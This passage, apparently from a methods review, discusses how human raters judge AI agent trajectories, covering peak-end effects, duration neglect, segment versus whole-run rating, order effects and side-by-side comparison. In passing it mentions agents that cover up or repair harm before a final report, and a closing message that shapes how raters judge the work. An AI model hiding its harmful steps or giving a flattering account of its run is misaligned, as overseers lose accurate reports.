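People who judge an experience by the plain average of its moments will also neglect its length. They will also judge a painful experience less harshly if it continues with milder pain, as Fredrickson and Kahneman point out. For example, adding a rating of 4 to discomfort ratings of 2, 5 and 8 raises the total from 15 to 19 but lowers the average from 5 to 4.75. So a preference for the longer series shows that people aren't adding up the discomfort, but it doesn't show that they consider only the peak and the end.

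The largest review of the evidence leaves this question open. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661) between the peak and end of an experience and people's later verdicts on it. The peak and end predicted these verdicts better than the first moment, the least intense moment, the trend or the amount of variation did. Length had essentially no effect. But the plain average of all the moments predicted verdicts about as well as the peak and end did.

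That last result weakens the claim that people ignore everything but the peak and the end. Those two moments are part of the average, and an experience with a terrible worst moment usually has other bad moments too. The peak and end would therefore predict verdicts fairly well even if people gave every moment equal weight, and so would the average if people used only the peak and end. We can't tell from a strong correlation with either measure which one people use.

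Sequences that the two rules rank differently would be more informative. The shop agents are an example: A has the higher average, 3 to 1.2, but B has the higher peak-end score, 5 to 3. A developer could write a few such pairs and see which agent raters choose.

Both rules conflict with the sum when trajectories differ in length, and duration neglect is the better-supported of the two findings. Under either rule, A gets no credit for its last three bug fixes. The average and the sum always rank trajectories of equal length the same way, so matching lengths removes the conflict for raters who average. It doesn't help with raters who follow the peak and the end, since A and B already have six steps each.

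### How much the peak and end add to the average

Researchers can also test whether the peak and the end help predict a verdict when they already know the average. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) did this with everyday happiness in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*. Over four weeks, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland reported several times a day how happy they felt, giving 131,575 reports. Everyone then rated how happy they were in general, and some also answered one of two narrower questions.

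The table shows how much of the variation in people's answers each person's average report explained, first alone and then with the happiest and last reports added.

| Question | People | Average alone | With peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general | 1,889 | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Happiness over the past four weeks | 411 | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| Average answer given during the four weeks | 374 | 54.9% | 55.1% |

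The average explained much more of the variation in people's overall judgments than the peak and end did. Adding the peak and end moments made a statistically significant difference only for the first question, where they explained another 2.4 percentage points. Scharbert and colleagues also tried using the happiest and last days, or the happiest and last weeks. Across all these versions, 10 of the 18 peak and end effects were significant, but adding them never explained more than three extra percentage points.

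This test may understate the importance of peaks. People reported their happiness on a six-point scale, and most had a happiest moment near the top of it, so peaks varied little from person to person. A month of ordinary life also differs from a single task with a clear beginning and end. Still, the results make it hard to argue that people generally base their verdicts on the peak and the end and ignore the rest.

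The wording of the question also affected people's answers. They were closest to the actual average when the question reminded people of their earlier reports and asked what their average response had been. A developer who wants raters to consider the whole run could have them record judgments along the way and then refer to those judgments in the final question. But this would make the verdict more like an average, which doesn't account for the run's length.

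People also seem to remember pleasant and unpleasant feelings differently. In a survey, 1,812 American adults reported their feelings on seven consecutive evenings and then looked back on the week. The average over the week mattered most for both kinds of feeling, but participants gave extra weight to the last day and not the best one when recalling positive feelings, and to the worst day and not the last one when recalling negative feelings. The same pattern appeared in a smaller group of 162 people, but the differences between positive and negative feelings were not statistically significant.

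If this carries over to agents, a rater asked about the harm B did might focus on the lost addresses, while one asked about the good it did might focus on the payment repair at the end. A single question about overall quality would mix the two judgments in unknown proportions. The peak-end rule may not apply to small, simple positive experiences, since Mah and Bernstein (2019) concluded that it has little or no effect on how people judge them.

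### Why the last moment sometimes matters

Later experiments reproduced the findings usually cited as evidence for the end effect, but found that they came from other processes and not from extra weight given to a moment simply because it comes last. It is therefore as important for a developer to know why an ending affects a verdict as to know that it does.

One possible reason is that people treat an ending as information about the whole. In an earlier experiment by Fredrickson, people talked with a new acquaintance in three half-hour sessions. Those who believed the interaction would finish that day formed an impression of the relationship that closely matched how they had felt in the last session. There was no such match among those who expected to meet again on another day. The last session was equally recent for both groups, so recency alone can't explain the difference.

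An ending can also change how people judge what came before it. Carmon and Kahneman studied people waiting in simulated queues. Those who joined an unusually short queue felt good for quite a while because they hoped to finish soon. When they didn't, their mood dropped sharply, and their overall verdicts reflected only the final disappointment. A rater might react similarly to an agent that seems close to a solution for most of a run and then fails. This reaction is correct if the rater is supposed to judge the final state.

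The end of an agent's run often contains the most useful information, such as whether the final tests passed, but the last line of a segment cut from the middle of a run usually has no special importance. Fredrickson's result suggests that raters might give that line less weight if they know the agent kept working afterwards. Labeling each segment to show whether the agent kept working would be a simple precaution, but its effect on raters of AI agents is unknown.

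### Living through an experience, watching it and reading about it

The students who held their hands in cold water judged their own pain, whereas a rater of agent trajectories judges an agent's work, usually by watching a recording or reading a log. The classic film study falls somewhere in between, because its students watched a screen but rated how the clips made them feel.

Some evidence does come from observers. In a study of 101 colonoscopy patients that preceded the randomized trial, the doctor and nurse present also rated each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's own ratings. Kahneman and colleagues reported that the worst and final moments dominated the observers' ratings, which were unrelated to the length of the procedure even though procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. These observers were experienced professionals, so expertise in the task does not seem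 to prevent duration neglect.

People who only read about an experience can also judge it mostly by its peak and end. Varey and Kahneman showed people lists of discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes by someone who was standing awkwardly or listening to a loud drill. Fredrickson and Kahneman report that the peak and the last rating together explained 94% of the variation in readers' verdicts, and that length explained only another 3%. Readers judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The list format may have contributed, since neglect of length can disappear when people see the same numbers as a graph.

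Position also affects judgments of sequences that don't describe someone's feelings. In *Retrospective evaluations of sequences*, Poirier, Kusev and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate the pleasantness of word lists. The ratings depended on where a negative item appeared in the list and on how easy it was to remember. Sörqvist and Marsh, in a paper accepted in July 2025, found that people judging environmentally significant sequences give more weight to what came last. This is closer to the rater's task because it concerns how events affect the world rather than how they felt.

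Even so, a long agent log differs from all of these materials. Readers can scroll back to check a step, which should make them rely less on memory. But a log of 65,000 tokens contains far more than anyone can keep in mind, which could make them rely on it more. The log also usually ends with the agent's closing message, so if readers give the end extra weight, some of that weight goes to the agent's own account of its work. Ratings of an AI detector also show duration neglect, but otherwise applying these findings to judgments of AI is an extrapolation.

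### Looping the video as a partial remedy

At least one team that trained agents on human preferences considered the peak-end rule. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) built reward models that people can read as a series of simple tests. They note in an appendix that adding up step values assumes that the rater assesses every step separately and sums the results accurately. They warn that someone watching a video might instead give more weight to its later and more intense parts.

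In Bewley and Lecue's main survey, 62 people compared pairs of short videos from four simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft and driving a small car around obstacles. The two videos in each pair played side by side, so neither came first. The videos looped endlessly and participants had no time limit, so they could review every part as often as they liked. Bewley and Lecue hoped this would partially reduce the peak-end effect.

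They did not test whether it did. Every participant saw looping videos, so there was no comparison group that saw each video once. The resulting reward models trained agents well on two of the four tasks and poorly on the other two, but without such a group we can't tell what looping contributed to either result. Bewley and Lecue attribute the failures mainly to how the trajectories were selected. In a maze task, for example, most runs that reached the top third of the maze also reached the goal, so the model rewarded the whole area.

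Looping probably has only a limited benefit. It helps a rater who has forgotten the middle of a video, but forgetting is only one possible cause of the problem. Most of the students in the cold-water study remembered which trial was longer and still gave its length little weight. Fredrickson and Kahneman suggest drawing people's attention to time more explicitly, which for agents could mean showing each run's length beside it. Looping is also impractical for a log that takes three hours to read.

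A direct test would be fairly simple for short recordings. A developer could show the same pairs of videos to two randomly assigned groups, with the videos looping for one group and playing once for the other. Some pairs should compare a steady run like A with a run like B, using versions of B that have the large success at the end and at the beginning. If looping works, moving the success should change choices less in the looping group.

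## Rating whole trajectories, segments or single steps

A developer can ask raters to judge segments or single steps instead of the whole trajectory, and then do some of the combining into an overall judgment that raters would otherwise do.

A whole trajectory may be too long for a rater to remember, and a single label for it doesn't show which steps mattered. A segment is easier to judge but may end before the consequences appear. Scores for single steps show where the good and bad work is, but someone has to choose a rule for combining them.

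### Why early clips lasted only a second or two

Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds to make good use of their raters' time. Raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun. On the robot tasks, single frames would have required many more comparisons to get the same results.

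Akrour and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected roughly 100 times as many comparisons, using less than 10 times as much human time.

Short clips work if a rater can tell from a second or two whether the behaviour is good, as with a robot that stays upright or falls over. They worked less well for some of the Atari games. With human feedback, the agent never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

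In longer tasks, an agent can take many steps after a mistake. In the failed runs that Zhang and colleagues collected, a median of 48 steps followed the decisive error, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 did. These figures don't measure how long the errors went unnoticed, but some clearly did go unnoticed. One travel-planning agent treated the nightly price of its lodging as the price for two nights. It later checked the budget and corrected a separate arithmetic mistake, but left the lodging total wrong. A rater who saw only the segment with that correction would see a careful agent fixing its own mistake.

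Making the clips somewhat longer would not solve this problem, because a segment that contained both an error and its consequences could take up much of the run. The rater would then have to read a long log again.

### How cutting a sequence changes the overall verdict

Dividing a sequence can also change how people judge it as a whole. In *On the Making of an Experience*, Ariely and Zauberman (2000) played 54 students annoying sounds in four patterns. All four contained the same amount of sound, but two grew louder toward the end and two grew quieter. Each student heard every pattern both as a continuous sound and with five-second silences between its parts, and rated how annoying it was overall from 0 to 100.

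| Presentation | Louder at the end | Quieter at the end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 81.5 | 51.3 | 30.1 |
| Broken into parts | 74.3 | 58.8 | 15.5 |

The silences halved the effect of the ending, and asking for ratings along the way also reduced it. The difference was 27.6 points among students who only gave a rating at the end and 18.5 among those who also reported their annoyance from moment to moment. Ariely (1998), in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, had already found that continuous ratings of pain moderated people's later judgments of it.

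In a second experiment, 120 students watched simulated share portfolios rise and fall, then rated how satisfied they were with their performance as investors. The trend again affected their ratings less when the values changed in five distinct steps instead of smoothly. This task is a little closer to rating an agent because the students were judging performance, although it was their own.

Ariely and Zauberman propose that people remember an overall impression of each finished part but not its shape. They then combine these impressions mostly by averaging them. The shop agents show how much difference this could make. Suppose raters judge each part of B's run by its peak and end, then average the parts:

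| Where B's run is cut | Score for each part | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5 | 5 |
| After step 2 | 1, 5 | 3 |
| After step 3 | −2, 5 | 1.5 |
| After every step | 1, 1, −2, 1, 1, 5 | 1.2 |

Agent A scores 3 wherever we cut its run, so B goes from clearly better to clearly worse. The position of the cut matters as well as the number of cuts. A cut after step 2 puts the lost addresses in the same part as the payment repair, and the repair determines that part's score. A cut after step 3 puts the loss at the end of a part, where it lowers the score.

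*Differential partitioning of extended experiences* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2003) reports four experiments in which more breaks led people to weight the parts more equally, and breaks at high or low points affected their overall evaluations. A developer who cuts trajectories every 20 steps will put some breaks at high or low points by accident.

Dividing a trajectory into more segments doesn't stop raters from neglecting its length if they judge it by the average of its parts. The developer can correct this by collecting a score for each step and adding the scores, provided that zero means the step neither helped nor harmed.

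### When the whole scores lower than its parts

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, compared ratings of single images with ratings of whole sequences. In each of three experiments, 33 participants saw 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks, with red highlights marking some of the people. Participants believed that an AI had detected the highlighted people, but Müller had placed the highlights by hand. They rated the AI from 0 to 100 on each image, watched the sequence again and then rated the AI on the whole sequence.

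Some sequences contained plausible misses, where the person was hard to see or identify. Others contained obvious misses, or false alarms in which the AI highlighted an object.

| Experiment | Mistakes | Whole sequence | Average of the ten images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| 1 | Plausible misses | 66.2 | 74.5 |
| 1 | Obvious misses | 53.9 | 69.0 |
| 2 | None | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| 2 | Plausible misses | 65.3 | 76.1 |
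| 2 | False alarms | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| 3 | None | 95.8 | 96.1 |
| 3 | Plausible misses | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| 3 | Plausible misses and false alarms | 65.1 | 73.5 |

The two ratings were almost the same when the AI made no mistakes. Whenever it made mistakes, participants rated the whole sequence significantly lower than they rated its images on average, by 5 to 15 points.

Averaging makes brief failures look small. If a participant gives eight good images 95 each and two images with a missed person 40 each, the average is 84. The same participant may reasonably think an AI that twice overlooked a person near a railway deserves less.

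The whole-sequence ratings also depended little on how long a mistake lasted. In Experiment 1, sequences with misses in two images scored 68.9 on average, compared with 55.5 for three images, 56.1 for four to nine, and 57.8 for all ten. Only the difference between two images and the higher numbers was statistically significant, and the other two experiments showed the same pattern. This resembles duration neglect, because if every affected image lowered the average rating by the same amount, ten misses would lower it more than three times as much as three.

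Which rating is better depends on what the audit is for. Müller points out that a train's braking would depend on several consecutive images, so a momentary miss might do no harm. This is a reason to use the average, which also makes it easier to find the conditions in which the AI fails. Rating whole sequences is much quicker, and these results suggest it would not make an audit more lenient.

However, participants always rated the whole after its parts. Ariely and Zauberman's results suggest that rating the images first moved the overall rating closer to the average image rating, so people who rated only the whole might have given even lower scores. But rating each image may also have drawn attention to brief mistakes that people would otherwise have overlooked. No group rated only the whole, so we can't tell which effect was stronger. The participants were laypeople, and their ratings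 partly reflected how much danger a missed person was in.

*iOSWorld* (2026) found a similar result for agents, though with AI judges. One model judged a phone agent's work step by step, and another judged the full trajectory. The step-by-step judge gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from human annotators. It passed 188 criteria that the humans had failed, while the judge with the full trajectory passed 79. This may be because a step can look reasonable on its own without achieving what the task requires.

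### Single replies and whole conversations

Before agents became common, researchers faced the same choice with chatbots. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared one chatbot with three variants that they expected to be worse. In one method, online workers chatted with the bots and chose between two possible replies at every turn. In another, workers read two finished conversations and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to. The table shows how often workers favored the chatbot expected to be better.

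| Advantage of the expected winner | Choosing replies | Choosing conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | 74% | 77% |
| Larger model | 49% | 56% |
| Extra training on dialogue | 93% | 70% |

Neither method was consistently better at separating the chatbots. Smith and colleagues suggest that replies from the bot without dialogue training often made little sense in context, which someone in the middle of a conversation would notice immediately. Subtler differences may become visible only over a whole conversation. But the workers who chose replies were also taking part in the conversation, while the others were only reading, so the methods differed in more than the unit being rated.

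The results for single replies also depended on how Smith and colleagues combined them. In the comparison of reply lengths, the expected winner won 63% of individual choices. Leaving out the first reply, which was often a greeting, raised this to 67%. Counting which chatbot won more turns in each conversation raised it to 74%. They used this last rule in their main comparison because it generally separated the chatbots best, and that choice favours the reply method.

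Scores for individual replies can also fail to match the user's rating of the whole conversation. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) studied 687 spoken conversations that users had rated. For each conversation, an annotator then marked each of the system's replies as acceptable or not and gave an overall rating. The average mark correlated reasonably well with the annotators' overall ratings but not with the users'.

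Ghazarian and colleagues note that the annotators could reread the conversation, whereas users may have forgotten parts of what they had only heard. The annotators' two kinds of rating may also have agreed because the same person gave both. The users may have cared about something else, such as whether they enjoyed the conversation. In both dialogue studies, the overall rating was more closely related to later turns than to earlier ones.

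These chatbots are long out of date, and a dull reply in small talk rarely ruins the rest of the conversation the way an agent's early mistake can ruin a task. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about which unit is best for rating agents.

### What raters can agree on in an agent's work

More recent projects have collected step-by-step judgments of agents on a large scale. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided 305 computer tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent had to complete in order. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on and whether that subgoal was feasible. If it was, they also recorded whether the step made progress on the subgoal and whether it completed the subgoal. Each task took annotators 5 to 20 hours.

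The original step labels agreed very well with those of reviewers who labelled the same steps independently. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.99 on which subgoal a step targeted, 0.94 on whether it completed the subgoal, 0.87 on progress and 0.85 on feasibility. Progress can be ambiguous, for example when an agent adds a new function to a program but also introduces a bug.

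Annotators can still disagree when they are asked about single steps. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to name the step where a failed run went wrong, two annotators' answers were within five steps of each other only about half the time. Their question was about which step was responsible for the outcome, whereas Wang and colleagues asked what each step did.

Judgments of whole trajectories can also be consistent if the question is concrete. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students labelled whole runs as successes or failures, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

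*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) got worse results from a vaguer question. Annotators read the logs of 96 runs and rated overall progress, but their agreement was only 0.47. When they instead judged whether a run met specific requirements, they agreed perfectly, though only 12 of these judgments had a second annotator. The overall ratings also barely distinguished success from failure, averaging 8.9 out of 10 for runs that had passed the official tests and 7.9 for runs that had failed. The logs did not always show what was in the files the agent finally saved, so dividing the logs into smaller units would not have supplied the missing information.

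### Choosing a rule for combining the scores

Even perfectly reliable step scores don't determine which run is better without a rule for combining them. Suppose a third shop agent, C, makes six cosmetic fixes worth 1 each. B beats C by 7 to 6 if the scores are summed. C wins on the share of steps that helped, with six out of six to B's five. C also wins if any harmful step disqualifies a run.

Qin and colleagues report two such scores because each can mislead. The share of requirements that a run meets reflects partial progress, but it can hide one fatal violation among many successes. A stricter score records whether the run violated any requirement. They left out cases where the log didn't show whether a run had met a requirement, because counting them as failures would have treated missing evidence as evidence of bad work.

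Wang and colleagues count a subgoal as completed if an annotator marked it complete at any step, and they score the task by the percentage of subgoals completed. An agent that finishes a subgoal and later undoes the work therefore keeps its credit. The percentage also doesn't reflect wasted effort. Claude Opus 5 sometimes completed every subgoal but spent more than 50 steps on irrelevant actions, and those wasted steps appear only in the step labels.

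Carefully combining separate judgments can still produce a score closer to human preferences than a single overall score. When Qin and colleagues had a model judge each requirement separately, the combined scores agreed with people's choices between runs 73% of the time, compared with 61% for the same model's overall scores. The two figures come from somewhat different sets of pairs. They also describe only a model's scores, so they don't show that human raters would benefit equally.

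### Matching the unit to the task

Short clips suit behaviour whose quality is visible almost immediately, such as a robot's gait. They are a poor fit for coding, research or administration, where an action that looks sensible may cause a failure later.

Rating whole trajectories is better for judging whether the task succeeded, or when quality depends on how the parts fit together. The person who set the task can often judge this well. In *CoArena* (2026), users submit a task and choose between two agents' runs without knowing which agent produced which.

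For long tasks with clear stages, subgoals are a useful unit between single steps and the whole trajectory. They divide the run between stages rather than at arbitrary steps, and raters can answer a concrete question about each one. The developer should also have someone check at the end that earlier subgoals are still complete.

Rating single steps is most useful for finding the cause of a failure or catching harm that the agent later covered up or repaired. It also takes the most time if people label every step. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers looking for the source of false or unsupported content took only 8 to 12 minutes per trajectory, but they started from a model's assessment of where the problem was, which may have influenced their answers.

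A developer can show raters more of the trajectory than the part they are scoring. Wang and colleagues' annotators labelled individual steps while working through the entire trajectory, so they could take later events into account. When that would take too long, a developer could show a segment together with the later events that depend on it. For the segment in which B overwrites the addresses, the rater would also need to know that B never restored them.

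## Ordering events and ordering trajectories

A rater may like agent B better because it repaired the payment page at the end of its run instead of the beginning, which is a sequence effect. A rater may also score B lower if they read agent A's log first, which is a presentation effect. Developers can easily vary the order in which raters see runs. They can't rearrange the events inside a run without making it a different run, so they have to decide whether raters' preferences about the order of events should count.

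### When people want a series to improve

Economic models usually assume that people want good things sooner rather than later. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, found that this often holds for single events but not for series of events. They asked 95 Harvard students about free dinners, and 86% preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of these students, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when they would get both dinners, one in each month, 57% put the French dinner second.

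The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. Most people eat at home most nights anyway, so this change did almost nothing except remind participants that the French dinner was part of a series.

People care less about improvement when events are far apart. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with an unpleasant aunt and another with friends. When the weekends were consecutive and started immediately, 90% put the aunt first, but only 52% did when the second weekend was half a year away. An agent's steps follow one another closely, so raters probably see them as a series.

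The preference also appears with larger stakes. *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 2008) describes a 1991 survey by Loewenstein and Sicherman about salaries over five years, in which 83% of people preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Both salaries pay the same total, and someone with the falling salary could save the early surplus and spend it later.

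Frederick and Loewenstein give three reasons why people prefer sequences that improve. People enjoy looking forward to good things and want to get bad ones over with. Later events feel better when they follow worse ones. People also expect a trend to continue, even when researchers tell them it won't. Only the last reason clearly applies to someone judging a finished run, because the rater doesn't experience the steps. It is sensible to treat B's strong finish as a guide to its next task if B learned something along the way, but not if the most valuable fault happened to be last on its list.

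### A formula for improvement and spreading

Loewenstein and Prelec also found that people like to spread good events over time. Their model adds both preferences to the plain sum:

$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{n} u_t + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t + \sigma \sum_{t=1}^{n} |d_t|, \qquad d_t = \frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \sum_{i=1}^{t} u_i$$

Here $u_t$ is the value of event $t$ in a series of $n$ events, and $d_t$ is the value a person would have received by event $t$ at an even pace, minus the value they have received. It is positive when the better part is still to come, so a positive $\beta$ means the person likes improvement. The last sum measures how far the series departs from an even pace in either direction, so a negative $\sigma$ means the person likes good events spread out. If $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are both zero, only the total value matters.

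In the researchers' first study, $\beta$ averaged 0.28 and $\sigma$ averaged −0.13. The table applies these averages to agent B's steps in three orders, purely as an illustration.

| Order of B's steps | Total | Sum of $d_t$ | Sum of $\lvert d_t\rvert$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −2, 1, 1, 5 (payment repair last) | 7 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| 1, 1, 5, −2, 1, 1 (payment repair third) | 7 | −3.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
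| 5, 1, 1, −2, 1, 1 (payment repair first) | 7 | −11.5 | 11.5 | 2.3 |

Agent A works at an even pace, so its value stays at 18. B's value depends heavily on the order of its steps, but A's value is higher in every order. Under the peak-end rule, B beat A when the repair came last, because that rule ignores the total.

The averages come from 52 museum visitors who rated 30 possible orders of one very enjoyable weekend, two fairly enjoyable ones and two boring ones. According to the fitted model, 77% of them liked improvement and 67% liked spreading. The correlation between the model's predictions and their ratings averaged 0.52. The average was 0.38 for a model with a constant discount factor, and 0.08 when the researchers required that model to favour early rewards.

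The spreading term explains a pattern that no weighting of individual dates can produce. When 51 other visitors planned five Saturday dinners, 88% preferred a French dinner on the third Saturday to one on the first, with the other dinners at home. When both plans also included a lobster dinner on the fifth Saturday, only 49% preferred the French dinner on the third. If people only weighted individual dates, the lobster dinner would add the same value to both plans and leave their preferences unchanged. But people who wanted the two treats well apart now had a reason to choose the first Saturday for the French dinner.

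Most of this evidence concerns people's own pleasures. In Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, 101 students rated different ways of spreading the same number of lives saved or lost over three years. They preferred even distributions. The students' position was closer to that of someone rating an agent, since the outcomes affected other people. If the preference carries over to agents, raters may favour steady progress over a single late breakthrough that achieves just as much.

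### How the question changes the preferred order

People's preference for sequences that improve depends heavily on how researchers ask about it. Frederick and Loewenstein noticed that nearly every earlier study had asked people to rate sequences or choose between them, which draws attention to whether each sequence rises or falls, so they tried other questions.

In one study, 100 people waiting for possible jury duty distributed 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Almost half of the schedules were roughly even, and the rest were split between improving and declining. A second study, with 90 students, found much the same. People may divide things equally when asked to allocate them, so this method could hide a preference for improvement as easily as choosing between sequences could exaggerate one.

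Questions about money also removed the preference, and sometimes reversed it:

| Sequence or event | When people chose | When people named or compared prices |
|---|---|---|
| French and Greek dinners in successive months | 51% preferred the French dinner second | 37% would pay more to have it second |
| Three unpleasant or boring tasks on successive days | 73% preferred the worst task first | No difference in the payment they demanded |
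| Eating three ounces of ketchup | 81% preferred to eat it today | 14% demanded less money to eat it today |

Different people answered the two questions in each row. When 140 students answered both questions about the dinners, 131 gave consistent answers, and about two thirds wanted the French dinner first. The order of the questions still affected their answers. Of those who saw the pricing question first, 76% said they would pay more for the declining sequence, compared with 56% of those who saw the preference question first.

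Researchers also disagree about whether a preference for improvement explains choices about money that isn't tied to a particular source, such as a salary. In *Better Is Worse, Worse Is Better*, Scholten and Read (2014) offered people a choice between £75 today and £100 in a year. When the first option also included £5 in a year, fewer people chose it, even though it was worth more. Scholten and Read suggested that people disliked the drop from £75 to £5.

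A later experiment with 299 Chinese students cast doubt on this explanation. One group chose between 200 yuan in 26 weeks and 300 yuan in 52 weeks, and 82% took the 200. For another group, the smaller option also included 5 yuan in week 25. This made the option worth more than before, and its payments rose over time, but only 48.5% chose it. The extra payment may have made people think more about amounts and less about delays, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

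Raters of agent runs may therefore favor improvement when asked to choose between two runs but not when asked a different question. A developer could ask some raters which run they prefer and others how much they would pay for each agent's work. If only the first group favors runs with a strong finish, the developer has little reason to treat a strong finish as part of what raters value. Whether raters of agents would respond this way is unknown.

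### How an opinion changes as evidence arrives

A rater reading a log forms an opinion and revises it along the way. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model of this process (*Order Effects in Belief Updating*, 1992) predicts when early evidence will count for more (primacy) and when late evidence will (recency).

Let $S_k$ be the rater's opinion after $k$ pieces of evidence, from 0 (certainly a bad agent) to 1 (certainly a good one). Each piece has a strength $s_k$ between −1 and 1. In a slightly simplified form, the opinion changes as follows:

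$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k s_k, \qquad w_k = \begin{cases} a\,(1 - S_{k-1}) & \text{if } s_k > 0 \\ a\,S_{k-1} & \text{if } s_k < 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $a$, between 0 and 1, is the rater's sensitivity to new evidence. The full model allows it to differ for good and bad evidence. Bad evidence lowers a high opinion more than a low one because a high opinion has further to fall, and good evidence raises a low opinion more than a high one.

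Suppose a rater starts with an opinion of 0.5 and has full sensitivity ($a = 1$). The payment repair has a strength of 0.6 and the lost addresses −0.6. If the repair comes first, the opinion rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the loss comes first, the opinion falls to 0.2, then rises to 0.68. In both orders, the second event changes the opinion more than the first.

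But attention can fade. The final column of the table shows what happens if sensitivity drops to 0.3 for the second event.

| Order | After the first event | After the second event | After the second event, with less attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, then loss | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Loss, then repair | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

Now the first event wins. In this example, the switch happens when sensitivity to the second event falls below about 0.63.

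Two good events give the same result in either order, because each shrinks the distance between the opinion and 1 by a fixed proportion, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. This form of the model therefore predicts order effects mainly for mixed runs like B's. Hogarth and Einhorn use another form for estimates, such as estimates of average quality. In that form, each item moves the opinion toward that item's level, so recency can occur even if every event is good.

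The predictions also depend on when people give their judgment:

| Evidence | Judging after each item | Judging once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Few, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Few, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Many items | Pressure toward primacy | Pressure toward primacy |

When people judge once at the end, they can start from the first item and make a single adjustment for everything else, but that adjustment is usually too small. If the items are too complex to combine this way, people update after each one without being asked, and the recency effect returns. In a long series, people become less sensitive to new evidence as they tire or settle on a view.

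Agent logs are complex and long. Hogarth and Einhorn counted a series as long from about 17 items, and most agent runs described earlier are far longer. In their model, complexity favors recency and length favors primacy, so a developer can't tell from the model alone which will dominate. A rater who skims the middle and studies the final test results may not fit either pattern.

Asking for a judgment after every step may not help. Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts that when people judge a short series this way, later items influence them more than earlier ones. Ariely and Zauberman, however, found that continuous ratings reduced the influence of a sound's ending. Their listeners rated annoyance, while Hogarth and Einhorn mainly studied how people weigh evidence for or against a claim. Agent raters do some of both, so the effect of running scores on their judgments needs to be tested separately.

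A rater's judgment of a trajectory also depends on the opinion they start with, which may come from the previous log or from a summary placed before the evidence. If every rater reads trajectory A before trajectory B, any order effect biases all the labels in the same direction. Showing B first to half the raters prevents this, although individual labels may still be distorted.

### Judging trajectories alone or side by side

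Raters can also see runs one at a time or two together. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) showed that people's preference between two options can reverse depending on whether they see them separately or together. Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked like new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

| Dictionary | Price when seen alone | Price when seen together |
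|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. The number of entries therefore had little influence until people could compare the two books. Hsee's general explanation is that people give more weight to features that are hard to judge alone when they compare options side by side.

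Agent runs have similar features. Suppose one agent fixes twelve faults and writes a messy closing message, while another fixes six and writes a tidy one. A rater who sees only one run may not know whether six faults is a good result, but can easily tell whether the message is tidy. The second agent could therefore score higher than the first when raters judge the runs separately, but lower when they compare them. Length may also count for more in comparisons, as it did when people compared the pain records described earlier side by side.

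Comparing trajectories is better when the feature that is hard to judge alone matters, as the number of repaired faults does. But comparison can also exaggerate differences that users would never notice, such as a few seconds of running time, because a user normally sees only one agent's work. When raters score trajectories separately, developers can make hard-to-judge features easier to assess by providing a reference point, such as the number of faults a typical agent fixes on the same task.

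Seeing two sequences together isn't enough to make people prefer the one that improves. When Frederick and Loewenstein asked 150 students how much they would want to be paid for the unpleasant tasks in each order, 65% named the same amount for both, and the rest were split almost evenly over which order should pay more.

### Whether early or late turns count for more

Two recent metrics for AI conversations combine scores for single turns into a score for the whole conversation, but they are based on opposite assumptions about order.

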